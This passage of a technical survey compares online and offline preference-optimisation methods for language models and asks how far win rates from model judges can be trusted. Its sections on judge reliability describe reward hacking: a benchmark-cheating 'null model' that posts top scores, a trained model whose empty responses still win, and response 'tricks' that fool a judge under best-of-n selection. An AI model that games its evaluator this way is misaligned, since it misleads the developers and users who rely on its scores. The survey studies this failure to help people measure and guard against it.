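|---|---|---|
| Online IPO | 79.1% | 60.8% |
| IPO-MD, which samples from a mixture of the current and reference models | 77.8% | 60.0% |
| Nash-MD-PG, a policy-gradient form of Nash learning | 72.9% | 48.0% |
| Online hinge loss (SLiC) | 72.8% | 50.7% |
| Online DPO | 72.7% | 50.0% |

Calandriello and colleagues fixed the RL baseline's checkpoint after comparing runs at 10,000 steps. They allowed the other methods up to 30,000 steps and kept whichever checkpoint did best against RL. This put RL at a disadvantage, so the table is weak evidence of how far surrogates beat RL.

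The comparison with Nash-MD-PG is more useful, because both methods had the same preference model and selection procedure. Online IPO won 62.1% of the time, although the two methods have closely related expected updates. Online IPO's gradient uses both responses in a pair, where Nash-MD-PG's uses one, and Calandriello and colleagues give conditions under which using both makes the gradient less noisy. If lower noise explains the gap, the result supports Zhang and Ranganath's view that optimisation matters, on a different task and with different code.

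*Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) argues that asking a language model judge for binary preferences limits online AI feedback, and that the surrogate losses come from offline training without being properly adapted to fresh data. Its proposed method trains on the judge's numerical rewards instead.

### Is it the fresh responses or the preference model?

By 2024, several groups had found that online methods beat offline ones. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) tested explanations for this gap based on the data, the loss, optimisation and model size. In the same year, Tajwar and colleagues examined when sampling from the current model and contrastive losses help. Xu and colleagues compared DPO with PPO and also found that the online method, PPO, did better.

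Zhang, Zhou and Cai's *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) argues that the first two studies overlooked the quality of the reward model. Unlike offline DPO, iterative DPO first fits a separate preference model to the same data, then uses it to label new responses. It collects no new human judgements, so its advantage must come from better use of the existing ones.

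One comparison used Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters on the HH dataset. A 7-billion-parameter reward model labelled the data and scored the results. Iterative DPO, with three rounds of new responses, had a higher win rate than offline DPO at both sizes. A separate preference model also judged generated responses more accurately than the DPO model's implied preferences did.

That comparison changes two things at once, since iterative DPO uses both a separate preference model and new responses. Zhang and colleagues' method, DP3O, separates them by training a preference model and using its probabilities as soft labels on the original pairs, without generating new responses. They report results comparable to iterative DPO with about 42% less training time, which suggests that a good preference model can provide much of the benefit without new responses.

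In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the opposite case. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 user prompts and gave every method the same separate reward model. For DPO, they paired the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt and varied how often the model generating those responses received the latest weights. Offline DPO always used the starting model's responses, online DPO updated the generator at every step, and semi-online DPO updated it every 5 or 10 steps.

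| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0, judged by GPT-4-1106 | Arena-Hard, judged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 5 steps | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Online DPO beat offline DPO by 30 points in length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval. Both used the same reward model, so having a separate preference model cannot account for the gap. Fresh responses mattered a great deal in this experiment, which shows that labels from a good reward model are not always enough. This does not contradict the results for DP3O, which uses soft labels and smaller models. The responses did not have to be completely up to date, since updating the generator every ten steps was almost as good, by the same measure, as updating it at every step.

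The surrogate, online DPO, also did about as well as GRPO, which optimises reward by policy gradient. Online DPO scored higher on AlpacaEval and GRPO scored higher on Arena-Hard. The error bars Lanchantin and colleagues report reflect variation in evaluation, not between training runs, so repeating the training could reverse either result.

DPO runs often diverged suddenly, though a larger stabilising constant in the Adam optimiser made this less common. Responses grew longer because the reward model gave longer responses higher scores. Online DPO on user prompts also lowered accuracy on Math500, a set of mathematics problems, from 47.4% to 35.0%, so a large rise in win rate can come with a serious loss on other tasks.

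*Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, a 2025 paper, compared an online surrogate with RLOO, another policy-gradient method. The surrogate trained more stably, controlled the KL divergence better and reached higher rewards. Among offline methods, DPO and SimPO performed about equally well after careful tuning. Online training depended critically on the quality of the reward model, so it is advisable when a strong reward model or an automatic checker is available.

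### Scale, seeds and compute

Results from small models may not carry over to larger ones. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared SFT, 20 variants of DPO and online reinforcement learning at several model sizes. It measured accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rather than win rate.

With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, online reinforcement learning reached 32.5%, slightly below the best offline methods, while using 46 times as much compute. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it reached 58.0%, compared with 54.4% for SFT and 49.8% for DPO. The proposed explanation is that the larger model produced enough correct solutions to learn from. This is consistent with policy gradients learning slowly when good responses are rare. Zhang and Ranganath's low results for direct training might likewise improve with a stronger starting model.

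The DPO variants differed far less. At 1.5 billion parameters, with five seeds per variant, only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, and it performed worse. But at 7 billion parameters, SimPO had the highest accuracy of the offline methods. Changing the surrogate's formula may therefore matter less than changing the data or the scale, at least for mathematics.

Richer labels are another way to improve offline training. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, add the difference between the two responses' ratings to the DPO loss. They cite a bound on how far DPO falls short of the best penalised reward. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is

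√( C · R² · exp(4R) / N )

where N is the number of pairs, R is the largest possible reward and C measures how poorly the data covers the policies under consideration. Raising R from 2 to 3 means that DPO needs about 120 times as many pairs for the same bound. Accurate rating differences remove the exponential factor. On AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two of the three rating-based methods had the highest average win rates against the reference model across three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each average covers three different starting models, so its spread does not measure variation between seeds.

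None of these comparisons fully equalises compute. Online methods use more compute for generation, and a developer using an offline method could spend the same money on more labels or a better preference model. So far, the results suggest that fresh responses usually raise win rate when a good judge is available, and that training on them with a surrogate loss can work about as well as using a policy gradient.

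The table below shows the trade-offs. Only the win rates for offline DPO, online DPO and GRPO are comparable with each other, because all three are the AlpacaEval results above. The online IPO figure is measured against Calandriello and colleagues' RL baseline, and the PPO range covers all 72 of Zhang and Ranganath's settings.

| Method | Data needed | Generation during training | Stability | Guarantee | Measured win rate |
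|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on preferred responses | Winning responses | None | High | Fixed gain, at most 67% after one round | Close to prediction |
| Offline DPO | Labelled pairs | None | Good with a strong KL penalty | Shares RLHF's optimum under Bradley-Terry, if the data has enough coverage | 53% |
| Online DPO | Prompts and a judge | At least two responses per prompt; can run in parallel if semi-online | Sudden divergence in some runs | RLHF's optimum is a stationary point under Bradley-Terry | 83% |
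| Online IPO | Prompts and a preference model | Two responses per prompt | Consistent over three seeds on one task | Expected update is that of self-play on win rate | 79% |
| PPO on win rate or reward | Prompts and a preference or reward model | One response per prompt, plus an opponent's for most objectives | Poor in the small-model test | Regularised correspondence and consistency | 34% to 70% |
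| GRPO on reward | Prompts and a reward model | A group of responses per prompt | Less stable with length normalisation | As for RLHF, if the reward model is accurate | 75% |

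## How far a measured win rate can be trusted

Most win rates in these comparisons come from model judges such as GPT-4, not from people, and often the same judge also supplied the training labels. Both surrogate and direct methods are meant to produce outputs that people prefer, so either can appear to succeed by fitting the judge's mistakes.

Some mistakes do little harm. Suppose a judge gives the wrong verdict on a share e of comparisons, whatever the responses say. A true win rate W then measures as

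e + (1 − 2e) · W

With e = 0.2, true win rates of 60% and 55% measure as 56% and 53%. The better model still scores higher, but the gap shrinks from 5 points to 3, so detecting it takes about 2.8 times as many comparisons. Mistakes that depend on the response are worse, because they can reverse the order of two models and training can teach a model to write responses that cause them.

### One recipe under four judges

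*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) compares random selection of the pairs to label with active selection, which looks for prompts where the model is uncertain and then for pairs with a large gap in implied reward. Lee and colleagues trained small models with online DPO under several judges. In each run, the same judge labelled the training pairs and measured win rate against the SFT starting model. They separately tracked average accuracy on seven standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

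The table gives their results for Qwen3-1.7B on harmlessness prompts, averaged over three seeds.

| Judge | Win rate, random pairs | Win rate, active selection | Accuracy change, random pairs | Accuracy change, active selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-large, a weak reward model | 97.9% | 96.7% | −5.3 points | −2.1 points |
| Beaver-7B, a safety reward model | 60.2% | 60.5% | 0.0 | −0.6 |
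| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B, a strong reward model | 60.9% | 61.5% | +1.2 | +0.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |

The win rate was highest under the weakest judge, and the models trained on that judge's labels were the only ones to lose much accuracy. Each judge scored only the models trained on its own labels, so the table does not show how the judges would rate the same model.

Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2B lost even more accuracy under DeBERTa with random pairs, 11.5 and 12.4 points on average, but those averages are weaker evidence. The standard deviations of the win rates imply that one of the three Llama runs had a win rate of only about 29%, and one of the Gemma runs about 42%. If those were the runs that lost accuracy, their low win rates did reflect the loss. On helpfulness prompts, all three models gained accuracy under DeBERTa, and their win rates with random pairs were 89%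 to 96%.

A strong judge did not prevent collapse either. With Skywork as judge and random pairs from UltraFeedback, Gemma-2B lost 9.6 points on average. The published spread implies that at least one of the three runs lost more than 19 points, yet all three had win rates between 49% and 57%, so win rate alone would not have revealed the collapse.

Oh and colleagues conclude that active selection has a negligible effect on win rate. Most of the Skywork runs support this, with active and random selection differing by less than five points in six of nine comparisons. But under the GPT-5 judges, random selection won all six comparisons, by 3 to 19 points. The results give little reason to use active selection, which took 20 times as long per training cycle, but they do not show that stronger judges give all methods similar win rates. They also concern the choice of pairs, so they do not show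 whether differences between losses would shrink in the same way.

### Length and fixed answers

The best-known bias of model judges is a preference for long answers. AlpacaEval 2.0 corrects for it with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdicts from the two models, the difficulty of the prompt and the difference in length between their answers. The length-controlled win rate is the regression's prediction with the length term set to zero.

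For example, suppose the fitted log-odds of winning are 0.2 for quality plus 0.6 for extra length. The raw win rate is then 69%, and the length-controlled win rate is 55%. The correction assumes length itself has no value. If some answers are longer because they cover more of the question, the regression may remove part of a real improvement. It also doesn't correct for other biases, such as a preference for headings or a confident tone.

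*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) shows that large errors can remain in a win rate after it is corrected for length. Its "null model" gives the same irrelevant response to every prompt. It had a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, all top-ranked results at the time.

Someone designed that response to cheat, so the scores are weak evidence of how much ordinary models benefit from the same weakness. But training can also lead a model to give the same response to every prompt without anyone intending it. In one of Oh and colleagues' runs, Gemma-2B trained against Beaver-7B wrote shorter and shorter responses to harmlessness prompts. By step 500, the measured win rate was above 70%, even though all 16 sampled responses were empty, which made them harmless but useless.

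Researchers still reported AlpacaEval results in 2026, and Arena-Hard now has a second version. New prompts alone would not stop a response that exploits the judge, but reading a sample of the winning answers would expose an empty response or the same response to every prompt.

### Why better optimisation can make results worse

A judge can rank nearly every pair of the reference model's responses correctly and still be a poor target for optimisation. Suppose 1% of those responses contain a trick that makes the judge rank them above all others, although they are the worst. The judge orders all other pairs correctly, so it is correct on about 98% of pairs. Best-of-n sampling with this judge gives the following win rates against the reference model.

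| n | Win rate according to the judge | True win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 80% | 77% |
| 8 | 89% | 82% |
| 16 | 94% | 80% |
| 64 | 98% | 52% |
| 128 | 99% | 28% |

At n = 64, tricks make up 47% of the selected responses. The judge's win rate keeps rising throughout, so it cannot be used to detect this. A training method that follows the judge's win rate closely moves further down this table than one that follows it loosely. The looser method could therefore produce the better model, even though the judge would rank it lower.

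In Sriraman and Block's bound on lost win rate, the term for judge errors grows with n because best-of-n can make a response up to n times as likely as it is under the reference model. If the judge misorders a share ε of reference pairs, its estimate of the best-of-n win rate is therefore wrong by at most n · ε. In the example, ε is about 0.02, so the limit at n = 16 is about 0.32, while the actual error is 0.14. At n = 64 the limit exceeds 1, so it no longer constrains the error.

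Their alternative is to choose at random from a top-scoring fraction. With the top tenth, this gives a true win rate of 86% in the example, higher than best-of-n reaches at any n. The developer still has to choose the fraction without knowing how common the tricks are.

No selection rule can avoid every loss from judge error. For any rule that only samples and scores responses, Sriraman and Block construct a rare set of responses that are better than their scores indicate. The samples and scores are the same whether or not those responses are really better, so the rule cannot favour them. A comparison policy that produces them will win more often.

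Real judges vary widely in how much they can be exploited. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* applied best-of-256 to GSM8K, where the selected answers can be checked for correctness. With an older 1.4-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAssistant, accuracy rose by 4.2 points for Gemma-2-2B but fell by 0.5 for Llama-3.2-3B and by 1.5 for Qwen3.5-4B. With a newer 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, all three improved, by 23.7, 15.9 and 3.1 points respectively. The weaker judge reduced accuracy most for Qwen3.5-4B, which was already good at the task and had less to gain from selection.

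### Estimating win rate from logged comparisons

A developer who has human comparisons of the reference model's responses can sometimes use them to estimate the win rate of a different policy, without collecting new labels. This is called off-policy evaluation. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* derives an estimator of this kind for best-of-n. When the anchor is the source of the second response in each logged pair, the estimate is the average over comparisons of

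m + w · ( label − p )

The label is 1 if the first response won and 0 if it lost. A preference model predicts p, the chance that the first response wins, and m, the win rate for best-of-n on that prompt. The weight w is how much more often best-of-n would give the first response than the reference model would.

Computing the weight w normally requires the probability of a whole text, which many commercial interfaces do not provide. For best-of-n, the response's rank is enough. If a share u of the reference model's responses score lower, and ties are negligible, w = n · u^(n−1). The developer can estimate u by sampling and scoring more responses from the reference model. For n = 4 and u = 0.9, the weight is 2.92. If the preference model gave that response a 0.6 chance of winning and it lost, the correction is −1.75.

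If the weights are correct, the estimate is right on average even if the preference model is wrong. Responses are selected using the automatic score, but human labels determine the final figure, so the judge's systematic errors do not carry over directly into the estimate.

The method requires two responses drawn independently for the same prompt, the first from the model that best-of-n will sample. Many public data sets do not qualify because they mix responses from several models or deliberately pair a good response with a bad one.

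The data must also contain enough of the responses that the new policy would give. At n = 256 in the GSM8K tests, 3,973 logged prompts carried as much information as about 25 equally weighted ones, and nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 75% to 90% of the time. Those tests estimated accuracy; the paper derives the win-rate version but does not test it.

The same idea could help developers choose between training checkpoints, with w = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). They can compute this ratio for their own models, but it has no upper limit such as n. If log w is roughly normally distributed under the reference model, N comparisons give about as much information as N / exp(2 · KL) equally weighted ones.

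| KL divergence from reference | Effective size of 10,000 comparisons |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3,679 |
| 1 | 1,353 |
| 3 | 25 |
| 5 | less than 1 |

Logged comparisons could therefore rank early checkpoints but not ones that have moved far from the starting model, and they would have to be separate from the training data. Choosing the highest of several noisy estimates is also risky. For Qwen3.5-4B with the OpenAssistant reward model, a single sample (n = 1) was the best choice, and picking the number of samples n with the highest estimate lowered accuracy in 73% of repetitions. Keeping n = 1 unless a lower confidence bound showed an improvement reduced that to 14%. Developers choosing checkpoints could similarly keep the starting model unless a lower confidence bound shows that a checkpoint is better.

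### Whose preferences?

Even when human labels are perfect, disagreement between people is a problem. Suppose 45% of users rank a long summary first, a medium one second and a short one last. Another 45% rank them in the opposite order. The remaining 10% prefer the medium summary and are indifferent between the other two. The table shows each summary's win rate against an anchor that produces each of the three equally often.

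| Summary | Users who prefer long | Users who prefer short | Users who prefer medium | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 0.833 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.483 |
| Medium | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.533 |
| Short | 0.167 | 0.833 | 0.333 | 0.483 |

The medium summary has the highest win rate although only one user in ten ranks it first. Win rate here works like a Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the alternatives. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that, with enough training data, DPO's log-ratios also rank responses by Borda count, and that IPO uses the Borda count as its objective.

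Whether the medium summary is a good compromise depends on how strongly people feel. Suppose everyone values their first choice at 1 and their last at 0. If users in the two large groups value a medium summary at 0.8, its average value is 0.82, against 0.45 for a long one. If they rank the summaries the same way but value the medium one at 0.2, its average is 0.28, and a long or short summary would be better.

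Noisy choices reflect some, but not all, of this intensity. In Shirali and colleagues' summary example, three equal groups choose according to Bradley-Terry probabilities. The medium summary has the lowest average reward but the highest Borda count. Its lead is small, however: by their figures, its win rate is 50.2%, compared with 49.9% for the others.

The anchor matters more when people disagree, because there may then be no response that is best against every anchor. Shirali and colleagues describe such a case with two groups of equal size. One group gives three responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other gives them 3, 9 and 4. Raising the third response's share of the comparison data from 2% to 4% moves DPO's preference from the second response to the first, even with unlimited data.

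Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility an alignment method can lose in the worst case. They give each user a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and assume that users choose by the Bradley-Terry rule, with utility differences multiplied by a constant k. A larger k means more decisive choices. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any permitted policy could reach to the average utility the method reaches.

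Some distortion is unavoidable. Let k = 5, and suppose 19.9% of users value response a at 1 and every other response at 0, while the rest value a at 0 and every other response at 0.1. Comparisons between any two responses then split 50/50, so every policy has a win rate of 0.5. Yet a has an average utility of 0.199, about 2.5 times that of any other response. If each user supplies only one comparison, no method can tell which response is a. For large k, no method can guarantee a distortion below about k/2.

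Nash learning attains this minimum, while RLHF and DPO can have a distortion of about k even without a KL limit. With a KL limit, their worst-case distortion grows exponentially in k. Gölz and colleagues obtain this exponential growth by using comparison data from a very different distribution than the reference model's, and they leave open how large RLHF's distortion can be when the two distributions match. These worst-case results show that the highest win rate against a fixed anchor need not mean the highest average benefit, but they do not show that Nash learning serves typical users better.

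Public leaderboards have the same weakness. Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models, gives each model a single Bradley-Terry score fitted to votes from people with different tasks and tastes. Gölz and colleagues warn that its top-ranked model could be much less useful on average than another model on the list. The ranking also depends on which models the site pairs, and the site deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

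Defenders of win rate can reply that it at least averages over a stated set of annotators, prompts and opponents. Average utility requires comparing how strongly different people feel, and Shirali and colleagues prove that anonymous comparisons cannot reveal the average reward. Zhang and Ranganath's uniqueness argument concerns only what preference data supports, so this criticism does not refute it, but the argument gives no reason to think that win rate's average is fair.

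The reply works only if developers say who the annotators were. A single model judge represents no identifiable population, and a win rate from one hides the choice altogether. Developers who know who their annotators are can publish a win rate for each group, which would show the split between long and short summaries that the overall figure hides. Collecting two labels from the same person also helps. Shirali and colleagues use such pairs of labels to make an approximate correction to DPO's objective, moving it towards the average reward.
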